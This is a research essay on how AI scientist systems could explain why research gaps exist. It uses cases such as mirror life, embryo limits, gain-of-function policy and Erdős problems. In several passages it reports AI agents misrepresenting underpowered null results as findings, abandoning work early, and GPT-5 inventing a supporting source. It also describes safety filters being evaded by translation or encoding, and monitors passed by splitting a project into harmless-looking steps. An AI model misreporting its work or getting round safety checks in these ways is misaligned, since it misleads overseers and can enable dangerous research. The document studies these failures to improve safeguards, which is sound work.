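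Failures produced by AI systems need particular care in interpretation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented negative results from underpowered tests as substantive findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

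Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. But another run with a different model showed nearly all the same weaknesses. If pipelines begin to publish their failures, a later system could take an agent's failed attempt as proof that the problem is hard, even if that agent had barely tried.

### Rewards that get stuck on failure

Designers of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, have long faced a related problem. To encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar places, some give it a curiosity bonus equal to its error in predicting what it will see next. But if the agent is in a maze with a television showing random static, it may stop and watch indefinitely, because it can never learn to predict the static.

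One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of the error itself:

learning-progress reward = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

Suppose the agent's error stays at 0.9 in front of the television but falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as it explores a new corridor. A bonus based on current error is then 0.9 for the television and 0.2 for the corridor. A bonus based on the reduction in error is 0 for the television and 0.4 for the corridor, so it rewards the agent for moving on.

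If an attempt at an idea fails and the failure isn't published, the idea's novelty score stays as high as before, so a hundred pipelines could try it in turn. A developer can prevent some of this waste without any cooperation from journals by keeping a shared log of failed runs and including it in every novelty search.

Rewarding progress would go further by basing part of the reward on how much an experiment changed the probability that an idea is right. Unlike static, a sound experiment that fails is still informative. In the example above, the study with 90% power moved the probability by 40 percentage points and the weak study moved it by only four, so the better study would earn about ten times the reward even though both found nothing. But progress is hard to estimate before an experiment runs, so this reward suits the end of a pipeline better than the choice of ideas at the start.

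### When a past failure is worth another try

A reward for progress can also lead a system to give up too soon, because every attempt at a problem may fail for decades before a new tool quickly solves it. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids is an example. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces machine-learning work on protein structure back to the 1980s and calls AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, a qualitative advance. He credits such breakthroughs partly to the sequence collections and alignment methods that biologists had built up since then. A system that read only the early work could have concluded that the problem was too hard, when much of the difficulty came from the limited data and methods of the time.

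The discount can allow for this if the difficulty weight is the estimated chance that the obstacle has gone, instead of a fixed 0.4. Suppose an attempt in 2010 failed because the team had only 500 labelled images, and a public collection now holds two million. A developer might put the chance at 0.7, so an idea with a raw novelty of 9 would score 6.3. If the earlier team had ample data and a sound design, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the score to 0.9. These weights are illustrative, but they depend on facts an assessor can check, namely why the earlier attempt failed and when the missing tool or dataset appeared.

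Whether another attempt is worthwhile also depends on its cost. A small computational experiment may be worth repeating even if it will probably fail, while a second clinical trial needs a much better reason. But repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If 20 pipelines independently test an effect that does not exist, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report success. Two of the researchers who wrote to Franco and colleagues got null results from TESS, then later published papers supporting their original hypotheses based on smaller, less representative samples.

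A retry is more convincing if the system states in advance which obstacle no longer exists, uses a test sensitive enough to detect the effect, and repeats any success on fresh data. An idea that meets these conditions deserves much of its novelty reward despite the earlier failure. That failure can even strengthen the proposal, because the new team can learn from it what to change.

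## Gaps left open because of danger or a ban

When an attempt failed for lack of data or computing power, it makes sense to try again once the missing resource is available. But when researchers avoided the work because it was dangerous, the removal of a technical obstacle is a reason not to try, because it makes the harm easier to cause.

A ban is the easiest cause of a research gap to document, because an assessor can look up its text, scope, jurisdiction and date. But when scientists avoid an experiment because it seems dangerous, they may leave no record. They don't file a report on the decision, and those who are seriously worried may not publish their concerns for fear of giving someone the idea.

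### Mirror life before and after the warning

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, but natural organisms almost always use only one. Chemists can make the mirror-image forms, and some are useful in medicines. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from these mirror-image molecules and able to reproduce. None exists. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria evolved to deal with ordinary bacteria, so mirror bacteria might evade both and cause catastrophic harm to people, animals and plants.

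In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary. Some of them had previously worked towards creating such organisms. Mint's opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* notes that the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research.

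A pipeline explaining the research gap on mirror bacteria in November 2024 would probably have given the wrong reason. WHO reports that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades but that nobody had assessed them thoroughly. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, scientists had mostly raised the concern privately in small meetings until shortly before the warning. A literature search would have found funded researchers working on the problem and major technical barriers. The system would have attributed the gap to difficulty, with good evidence, and the public grant would have looked like an endorsement.

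A month later the system could have cited a detailed public case that the work was hazardous, although many of the risks in it were extrapolations from existing science. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria. Institutions have since responded. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by two academics who co-hosted a recent conference on the subject at the National University of Singapore, lists a warning in March 2026 from the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General, a call from UNESCO's bioethics committee for a global moratorium, and an American ban on federal funding in July. No binding global prohibition exists, and many of the restrictions apply only to funding, so they don't cover privately financed work. Carnegie Endowment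 (2025) had recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

Technical difficulty is still a true explanation for the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes mirror organisms as not currently feasible, and the scientists behind the warning estimate that the ability to make them is at least a decade away. A system could therefore give an accurate, well-sourced explanation of the gap without mentioning danger.

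Because of that omission, the reward for a dangerous idea would rise as the danger became practical. The previous section suggested setting the difficulty weight to the estimated chance that the obstacle has gone, and the technology for building mirror bacteria is improving. The Straits Times reports more efficient synthesis of large mirror-image proteins, and a synthetic cell from the University of Minnesota that can copy its own genome and divide for a few generations. (The cell is not mirror life, nor alive in the usual sense.) If such progress raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5, an idea for building mirror bacteria with a raw novelty of 9 would earn 4.5 points instead of 0.9. A check therefore has to cover hazards even when another reason seems to explain the gap completely.

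The explanation also has to describe the hazard narrowly. "Researchers avoid mirror biology because it is dangerous" would be wrong about most of the field. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, and WHO does not consider mirror-image molecules a focus of concern. Scientists disagree about the steps between these molecules and mirror organisms. Some would stop at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make mirror proteins, while others worry about losing useful research. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a 2025 *Nature* commentary on whether scientists should stop research on mirror-image molecular biology at all.

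Few cases of restraint are this visible. Mint's columnist attributes the moratorium's success to five conditions: agreement that the harm could not be contained, no commercial investment, a small community, no state competing to do the work first, and pioneers willing to abandon their own work. This is one writer's explanation, but it suggests why some hazardous gaps have no public declaration for a pipeline to find.

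### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory has a much clearer history. An American government advisory board proposed it in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock also recommended it in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about this age, and the embryo can normally no longer split into twins.

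The 14-day limit on human embryo research was a compromise over the embryo's moral status. Warnock's committee did not claim that an experiment on day 15 would endanger anyone. A ban can therefore leave a gap even where there is no hazard, and an AI scientist system that treated every banned experiment as dangerous would misdescribe why the gap exists.

For decades the limit prevented very little, because nobody could keep embryos developing in culture for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in the United States and one in Britain, grew them for 12 to 13 days and stopped to respect the limit. An explanation of why research on later embryos is missing should therefore give technical difficulty as the main reason before about 2016, and treat the limit as a practical barrier only after that.

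Professional guidelines have also changed faster than national laws. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped prohibiting the culture of human embryos beyond 14 days and instead required specialized review where local law allows it. Official advisers in the Netherlands in 2023 and Britain's fertility regulator in 2024 recommended a limit of 28 days. None of these steps changed national law by itself, but a system that read only the news coverage could easily report that the 14-day limit had been lifted.

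Countries differ even more than these dates suggest.

| Place | Rule on research with human embryos | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No culture beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first | Criminal law |
| Germany | No research that harms or uses up an embryo, at any age | Criminal law |
| Switzerland | Only surplus embryos, only to obtain stem cells, and only up to day 7 | Federal law |
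| China | A 14-day limit | Government guidelines |
| United States | No federal time limit, but no federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos; state laws vary | Mainly a funding rule |

The explanation "the law forbids it" is incomplete without the jurisdiction and the laboratory's funding source. Comparing countries can also test the explanation. If a ban alone explains a gap, laboratories not subject to the ban should have begun to fill the gap. If they haven't, the explanation needs another reason, such as a professional rule or a technical obstacle.

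### Looking up a rule that keeps changing

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed so often that even a single lookup can take a lot of work. This research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments could make a pathogen more dangerous. The government paused funding for certain experiments in 2014, lifted the pause in 2017 and issued a broader oversight policy in 2024. A May 2025 executive order called for a replacement. According to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review, the new policy is dated July 20, 2026, and replaces the 2024 policy along with frameworks from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

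Suppose a pipeline at an American university proposes a federally funded experiment on a livestock virus and finds no similar published work. Its hypothesis is that such experiments are prohibited, which it would check as follows.

1. **Match the idea to a rule.** The 2026 policy covers any biological agent, so the name of the virus does not settle the matter. The system has to compare the experiment's possible results with seven listed outcomes, which include greater transmissibility and weaker protection from vaccines.
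2. **Read the scope.** Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the ban has two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving a listed outcome, and it must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society.
3. **Read the exceptions.** Under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), the text from the health department's preparedness office, research that might meet the definition can still receive money if an independent review body recommends it after finding that it does not. Purely computational work is also outside the ban unless it involves a foreign institution or person "of concern", according to the virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.
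4. **Find out whom the rule binds.** CITI Program, a research-training organisation, notes that the policy stops federal funding and that only further legislation could stop all such research in the United States. A privately funded laboratory could be free to do what a university may not do with a federal grant.
5. **Check the date.** Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance on applying the policy, so for several months an assessor may have the rule without the details of how a particular agency will apply it.
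6. **Compare the rule's date with the gap's age.** A policy from 2026 cannot explain why nobody ran the experiment in 2010.

The fifth step would have been harder at the end of 2025. The executive order had set a 120-day deadline for the replacement, which took more than 14 months. In the meantime, a search would have found the 2024 policy, an order to replace it, and two notices from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices as earlier steps. According to Reason (2025), NIH announced in July 2025 that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments under the second notice. A pipeline that relied on the most detailed document would have cited the 2024 policy, which officials were already dismantling.

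### Where a lookup fails

The 2026 policy also blurs the line between a prohibition and a hazard. Under the older approach, which Becker's Hospital Review describes as list-based, a program could check whether a pathogen was on the list. Now somebody has to judge the danger by predicting whether an experiment could have serious consequences for society. The flexible definition covers organisms that nobody thought to list, including mirror organisms, but makes it less certain which experiments are covered. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording could complicate the rules.

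Paraphrase causes a different failure. A rule may describe forbidden outcomes while a proposal describes only its intended benefits, so the two texts share few words. In *SafeScientist*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how disguised wording affects a safety filter for AI scientist systems. Their combined filter rejected 87% of risky requests in plain form, 68% after translation into Sindhi, a language with relatively little training data, and 54% after conversion into a text encoding. Without the filter, GPT-4o's rejection rate fell from 65% for plain requests to 0.4% for translated ones. These were deliberate attacks, and a pipeline's ordinary rewording would be milder. But rewarding a system more for ideas with no matching rule creates an incentive to describe ideas in ways that don't match.

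A lookup can also approve every step of a project that it would reject as a whole. No rule forbids consulting a public database or running a standard prediction program, but a series of such steps can amount to dangerous work. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that examines each tool request together with all earlier ones. The verifier caught 63 of 80 tasks in which SafeScientist's monitor had approved every step but a judge model considered the whole sequence unsafe. In one biology task, it blocked the third of three individually ordinary requests and steered the agent to a harmless organism.

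The verifier's record covers only one run of the pipeline, so if a user or a system splits a project across several runs, each run starts with an empty record. The success rate also varied, from 83% in biology to 64% in information science, where the dangerous sequences involve personal data more than materials. Swaminathan and colleagues add that their system finds earlier safety checks by matching keywords, so it can miss a hazard that goes by another name.

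Finally, legislators write rules for the science they know, and they wrote most embryo laws assuming that an embryo comes from fertilization or a similar process, such as cloning. Scientists can now assemble structures from stem cells that resemble early embryos, and it is often unclear whether a 14-day limit applies to them. A search that finds no applicable law would be correct, but the concerns behind the embryo laws would still arise. The International Society for Stem Cell Research updated its guidelines in 2025 to require oversight of all three-dimensional models of this kind, so a search limited to statutes would miss the most relevant rule.

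### Danger or taboo

Researchers also avoid subjects that are dangerous only to themselves. For *Forbidden Knowledge*, a 2005 article in *Science*, Joanna Kempner, Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American departments, in fields from neuroscience to sociology. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, which they generally considered valuable protection. Informal constraints, such as the expected reaction of colleagues, activists or the press, affected them even more. Some learned of a limit only after they or a colleague had crossed it.

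For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Cory Clark and colleagues used interviews to compile ten conclusions that professors might hesitate to state in public, then surveyed 470 psychology professors about them. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Those more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship. Almost all feared social sanctions if they stated their beliefs openly, and tenured professors were as afraid as untenured ones.

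The survey relies on self-reports and does not establish which conclusions are correct. But if people on one side of a question speak less, the published record will overstate agreement with the other side. A pipeline that reads this record could treat the question as settled when many researchers privately disagree. It could also find commentary that calls the subject harmful and cite it as evidence of hazard.

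Taboo fits none of the four reasons for a gap. Researchers have considered the subject, so they have not neglected it, and the work may be easy, legal and safe. If the check classified a taboo subject as hazardous and withheld the reward, pipelines would avoid it too. The scoring rule would then include a bias that began with a few cautious professors, and later systems would find the same gap after an even longer period of avoidance.

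The mirror life warning suggests what an assessor should require before accepting a claim of hazard. It named the people and organisms at risk, explained how the harm would occur, presented evidence for others to criticize, and stated what would change its conclusions. A claim that a topic is "toxic" or "too controversial" includes none of this information and usually concerns damage to the researcher's career.

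Some cases remain hard to classify. Opponents of a study on differences between social groups may fear that others will use its results to justify discrimination, which would be a real harm. The evidence for a real hazard can also be uncertain. The Straits Times commentary acknowledges that nobody can confirm some of the feared effects of mirror bacteria without creating the bacteria. Such cases need human judgment, ideally with at least one reviewer from outside the field, because specialists may share the taboo they are assessing.

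### When the explanation is itself dangerous

A check on why a research gap exists normally rewards specific evidence. For hazardous work this is a problem, because a precise account of why an experiment is dangerous may help someone carry it out. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes this kind of danger as an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

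Three of his categories apply to gap accounts. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a recipe. An idea hazard comes from a general concept, which can be enough to start a capable person in the right direction. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts matters most. A malicious reader faces thousands of possible projects and may not know which would do the most damage. A system that compiled the ideas experts avoid, with references, would greatly narrow that reader's search.

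Omitting the details from the published account would deal with data hazards, but a label alone can still draw attention to dangerous ideas. With the starting probabilities from the earlier worked example, 1,000 ideas would include 300 that are difficult, 60 that are hazardous, 40 that are prohibited and 600 with no obstacle. If the system publishes a correct label for each idea, anyone can pick out the 60 hazardous ones. If it labels all 400 obstructed ideas "not rewarded" instead, 15% of the ideas under that label are hazardous, compared with 6% of the full list. The shared label therefore reveals less than separate labels would, but it still narrows the search for hazardous ideas. A developer could reduce this risk further by limiting how many ideas an outsider can submit.

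The detailed account would then go only to reviewers with suitable training and a duty of confidentiality. Even they don't need a complete account at first, because the purpose of the check is to decide whether a person should look at the idea. The system can therefore stop gathering evidence as soon as the probability of hazard exceeds the referral threshold. Continuing to search for a complete explanation would produce a document that is itself dangerous.

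If the reason for a gap is secret, outsiders cannot verify it, and a developer could use a coarse label to hide a taboo or a commercial preference. Obvious secrecy can also attract attention, as Bostrom points out, because it suggests that there is something worth finding. The scientists who warned about mirror life chose to publish a long report. They had time to invite criticism and persuade funders because nobody could act on it for at least a decade. The same openness would be much harder to defend for an experiment that a small laboratory could run next month.

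### What existing safety screens catch

Developers of AI scientist systems have so far dealt with danger by screening for it. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that proposes hypotheses for a scientist's research goal, includes safety in its five default criteria, and one agent makes a preliminary safety assessment of each new hypothesis. To test the system, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used language models to write 1,200 dangerous or unethical goals on 40 topics and just over 2,000 safe ones. They report that it "successfully passed all checks".

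Including safe goals was a good decision, since a filter that rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. But Gottweis and colleagues give no breakdown of the results and call the analysis preliminary. They have understandably not released the dangerous goals, although other researchers can request them. The test also concerns the goals that users enter, whereas a gap-provenance check deals with ideas that the system generates. Gottweis and colleagues recognize that a safe goal can lead to an unsafe hypothesis.

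SafeScientist, from the University of Illinois, screens the user's request, the discussion among its agents, the use of scientific tools and the finished paper. Zhu and colleagues compared it with two other pipelines on 20 risky biology tasks, and a judge model scored safety on a scale up to 5.

| System | Tasks refused | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 0% | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15% | 2.45 |
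| SafeScientist without its request filter | 0% | 3.30 |
| SafeScientist with its request filter | 90% | 4.83 |

The top score counts each refusal as a 5. Eighteen refusals contribute 90 of the 96.6 total points, so the two tasks the system accepted average 3.3, the same score as without the filter. The filter therefore raised the average by refusing tasks, and there is no sign that it made the accepted research safer. The claim that the full system preserves scientific quality rests on the same two tasks, because the quality scores exclude refusals. The headline improvement of 35% is the rise from 2.45 to 3.30, so it applies to the version without the filter.

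SafeScientist's tool monitoring had a clearer effect. The share of safe tool use rose from 5.8% to 47.5% when a malicious user gave the instructions, but only from 43.3% to 50.0% when the user meant well, so half of the tool use was still unsafe even when nobody intended harm.

SciTrace, which adds its verifier and a shared record of warnings to SafeScientist, raised the share of safe tool use by an average of 14.3 percentage points across four models. Because the record is shared, a warning raised when the system chooses an idea still applies when it plans the experiment. Swaminathan and colleagues found that direct refusals rose by only 5.9 points, while redirections to safe alternatives rose by 12.2. The extra checks made each run 37–44% slower.

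These figures depend on GPT-4o as the judge. In an informal check of 60 tasks, its scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in materials science and physics. SciTrace also uses the same model to do the research and to assess its safety, so both steps can miss the same problems. All 240 research tasks in the benchmark are risky, so the results provide little evidence of how often either system would obstruct harmless science. *SciHazard* (2026), a newer benchmark with 2,400 harmful and 600 safe questions from 12 disciplines, could help measure that.

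### Whether an account adds anything to screening

None of these three systems checks why a gap exists, and for many hazards they would not need to. An experiment is equally dangerous whether experts have avoided it for years or nobody has thought of it. If nobody has thought of it, an honest explanation would attribute the gap to neglect and release the full reward. Direct screening for hazards is therefore necessary with or without a gap-provenance check, and it should come first.

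The account is more useful for prohibitions. A safety screen may pass a plan to grow an embryo to day 16, because the experiment threatens no one outside the laboratory, but it would be a crime in Britain. Only a rule lookup would catch this. Research can also be legal but dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the new American policy has officials monitor the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

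Requiring an explanation would help with hazards by bringing in other people's judgment. A model may have finished training before a warning appeared, or may not recognize the danger by itself. A search for moratoria, withdrawn projects and statements by former participants could reveal what it missed. If the screen passes an idea that informed researchers have deliberately avoided, their restraint should count against the verdict, because of the unilateralist's curse. The explanation could also correct an overly cautious screen by showing that the objections to a topic concern reputation rather than harm.

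*Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI scientist in cybersecurity, recommends that ethical and dual-use review should limit what the system plans, instead of only auditing finished work. It also recommends that people judge such a system partly by which questions it declines to ask and how it justifies those choices. The proposal offers these as principles and does not measure their effect.

Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving the same ideas to a safety screen alone and to a screen combined with a search for rules and warnings, then asking experts which additional referrals were justified. The ideas would have to include harmless ones, taboo ones, and some that predate a public warning about them, such as mirror life in November 2024. If the search for reasons found only what the screen had already caught, developers could keep the rule lookup and avoid the cost and risk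 of writing detailed accounts of danger.

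## Whether the stated reason can be verified

Suppose an AI scientist system proposes to prove an old conjecture about prime numbers. It says the conjecture is still open because nobody has tried to prove it, and cites two papers and a log of its searches. An assessor can check whether the papers support this explanation. Even if they do, somebody may have tried and failed without publishing. And even if the explanation is true, one correct answer could be luck, so the developer would have to test the system on many gaps to learn how often it gets the reason right.

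### Checking the sources

Language models have become fairly good at finding real papers. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes a large search of the mathematical literature with an OpenAI model. The references were generally accurate and easy to check, and the team saw no invented ones, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. Half of the team worked at OpenAI, but anyone can look up the papers.

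In a less reassuring case from the same collection, two researchers asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. The model gave a wrong answer and supported it by claiming that one of them had once asked the question on a website and received that same answer. Neither claim was true. An AI scientist's explanation of a research gap could contain the same error, because the system has to find sources that support a conclusion it has already reached.

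It can also take an expert to decide whether a real paper supports a claim. One problem in the GPT-5 search is whether certain integrals are finite along some path. The paper that answers it proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and mentions neither the problem nor the person who posed it. The theorem applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" lets a function be singular at some points, so the team had to read the paper closely. A judge model that compared the claim with the abstract could easily have rejected a correct citation.

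Claims of absence are even harder to verify. After the GPT-5 search, mathematicians began posting their own failed searches online, and Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. The codes question shows how weak this evidence can be. GPT-5 eventually produced an elegant proof of half the answer, but the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same proof online nearly three years earlier. The model named Alon's paper in response to a fresh query, but by then the researchers already knew about it. A log of several searches, worded differently and run with different models, is better evidence than one search, but the extra searches add less if all the models tend to miss the same papers.

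### The Erdős problems as a test of neglect against difficulty

Testing whether a stated reason is true requires gaps whose actual cause later becomes clear. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions in his papers. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website and marks each as open or solved. They make a good test because an attempt needs no laboratory, and people or software can check a proof. If existing methods solve an old problem quickly, difficulty becomes a less plausible explanation for why it stayed open.

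According to Bubeck and colleagues, "open" on this website roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A pipeline reports a research gap on much the same grounds.

At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. When two members of the team asked GPT-5 to search for solutions to the open problems, it found published solutions to 10 and noteworthy partial progress on 10 more. One solution appears in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper and depends on an earlier paper in German. Even the standard published review of the 1961 paper did not mention it. The 10 problems with published solutions were false gaps, so it would have been wrong to explain the lack of a solution by neglect or difficulty.

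Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, went further and tried to solve the problems. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 problems then listed as open. The agent's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Of those 63, only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and the other 50 answered a different one because of a misprint, an omission or an ambiguous term.

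| What the mathematicians found | Problems | What it suggests about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent located a published solution | 5 | False gap |
| The agent wrote its own proof, and people then found a published one | 3 | False gap |
| The agent apparently gave the first answer to part of the problem | 3 | A real gap that was easy to fill |
| The agent apparently gave the first answer to the whole problem | 2 | A real gap that was easy to fill |

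The figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in mathematics, point out that the 13 include old papers as well as new proofs, and that the 700 problems were counted as open based on the website's labels, without independent confirmation. At most five of the 13 were new solutions, and nobody knows how many of the 700 were both unsolved and correctly stated.

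Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. The case is persuasive for those problems. Their experts judged that none of the five new solutions would merit a research paper by itself, that some were at the level of graduate exercises, and that the right specialist could easily have found any of them. The conclusion does not extend to the other 687 problems, because an agent that can solve only easy problems would settle only easy ones even if the rest were hard.

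Even the five may not have been entirely neglected. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people found these solutions years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. If so, someone did pursue the question, but the published record cannot show it.

Checking whether the solutions were already known and whether they answered the intended question took longer than any other part of the work, and it reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. A community wiki shows the same pattern on a larger scale. By the end of June 2026, it listed 57 problems that AI had worked on largely alone and for which nobody had found comparable literature, and 24 for which somebody had found it afterwards. Jiang and colleagues warn that the wiki mixes complete, partial and incorrect results, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it is high enough that an assessor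 should date every finding that a problem was neglected and expect to withdraw some.

### Whether advance labels predicted what fell

Feng and colleagues assigned their reasons after seeing the results, and it is easy to call a problem obscure once it has been solved. Assigning labels beforehand is a fairer test, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) came close to doing this in September 2026 with *FrontierMath Erdős*. From the 652 problems open in August, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed the most difficult and interesting. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and most had received much attention over several decades.

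Five models made one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. The other four models, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts under looser conditions, often with more money. Across all its attempts it resolved five.

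| Problem | Question | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How small the numbers in a set can be if no two of its subsets have the same sum | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 |
| #74 | Whether a network can need infinitely many colours to keep linked points different, however close its finite parts are to needing two | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | Whether the sums of pairs from a large set must involve many different prime factors | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 |
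| #548 | Whether a network with enough links must contain every tree of a given size | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | Whether every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth rate for some forbidden network pattern | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 |

Of the remaining 63 conjectures, 56 were still unsolved after two to five completed attempts each. The label "difficult" therefore fit most of them, but this doesn't show that it predicted anything, because nobody gave Astra the same budget for the nearly 590 open problems that Bloom left out. If Astra had also solved 3% of those, Bloom's selection would not have predicted which problems it would solve.

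Results from other systems cannot replace this missing comparison. Aletheia apparently solved five of 700 problems (0.7%) on an unselected list, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite another agent that resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%) that nobody had selected for difficulty. Astra solved 3% of the hard list, more likely because it is a stronger model than because the hard problems were easier. Its score also understates its mathematical ability, since it may find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean.

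A fair test would be cheap to set up. Before any attempt, the system would explain why each problem is open and turn the explanation into a probability that a given model will solve it within a given budget. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, could then grade the result:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the problem falls and 0 if it does not

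A lower Brier score is better. If 3% of problems are solved, a system that ignores the reasons and predicts a 3% chance for every problem scores 0.029. If forecasts based on the system's explanations don't score lower than this, the explanations provide no useful information about difficulty, however well the system documents them.

The Erdős problems that AI systems have solved show that "neglect" and "difficulty" are sometimes poor categories for sorting cases. Bloom writes that many of these problems were obscure and could be solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But AI systems have also solved #90, #146 and #183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers and partial results. A rule that treated every problem solved by AI as neglected would misclassify these three.

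Erdős Problem #1 dates from 1931, and mathematicians had proved partial results about it since. Blaming difficulty for the gap would have been accurate, and it remains accurate now that a model has disproved the conjecture for $405, because a later solution shows only that the obstacle was not permanent. The disproof of #74 used an elementary argument, so people may have worked hard on the problem and still overlooked a route. Difficulty and oversight would then each partly explain why it stayed open.

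Counts of solved problems across mathematics are even less informative. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. They found 717 records of named open problems in the papers that disclosed a substantive use of AI. A language model labelled 71% of these records as fully resolved, based on the papers' own descriptions and without independent checks of the proofs. More importantly, few mathematicians write a paper to report that an AI system failed to solve a problem, so the 71% does not measure how many open problems were easy.

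### What an attempt can show

A successful attempt at a problem reveals much more about why the gap exists than a failed one. As a hypothetical example, suppose neglect and difficulty are equally likely explanations, and a low-effort attempt succeeds on 30% of neglected problems but only 2% of difficult ones. A success raises the probability of neglect from 50% to 94%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%, because most attempts fail either way.

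An assessor learns even less from a failure if the system gave up early. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave seven agents 40 mathematical problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026, with three hours for each. Without access to the literature, each agent solved between zero and three. Those running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's models typically stopped within minutes. When the agents had to use the full time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four problems instead of none, and GPT-6.1-sol solved seven instead of two.

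All 40 problems had solutions, so the early failures did not prove that the problems were extremely difficult. An explanation that relies on a failed attempt should therefore include how long the attempt lasted, what it cost and why it stopped. Even with these details, the attempt shows only how hard the problem is for one system today, and people may have left it open in the past for a different reason.

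### Why trying cannot test for hazard

If a system wrongly concludes that an Erdős problem is unsolved because researchers neglected it, trying to solve it wastes a few hundred dollars of computing. If the system makes the same mistake about a dangerous experiment, and its developer runs the experiment to test the explanation, the experiment can cause the harm that other researchers were avoiding.

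One run without an accident is weak evidence that an experiment is safe. If each run has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, ten runs in a row will pass safely about 90% of the time. Technical success is evidence against the claim that an experiment is too difficult, but not against the claim that it is too dangerous. If a laboratory built a mirror bacterium, it would refute the claim that nobody can build one, but it would also make the warning about the bacterium more urgent.

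If the stated reason for a gap is that the research is prohibited, an assessor can check this by reading the rule, without anyone attempting the research. Checking a claim that the research is too dangerous requires indirect evidence: an argument about how the harm would occur, experience with safer substitutes, or the judgment of people who know the field. Any of these can be wrong, and there may never be an outcome that reveals the error.

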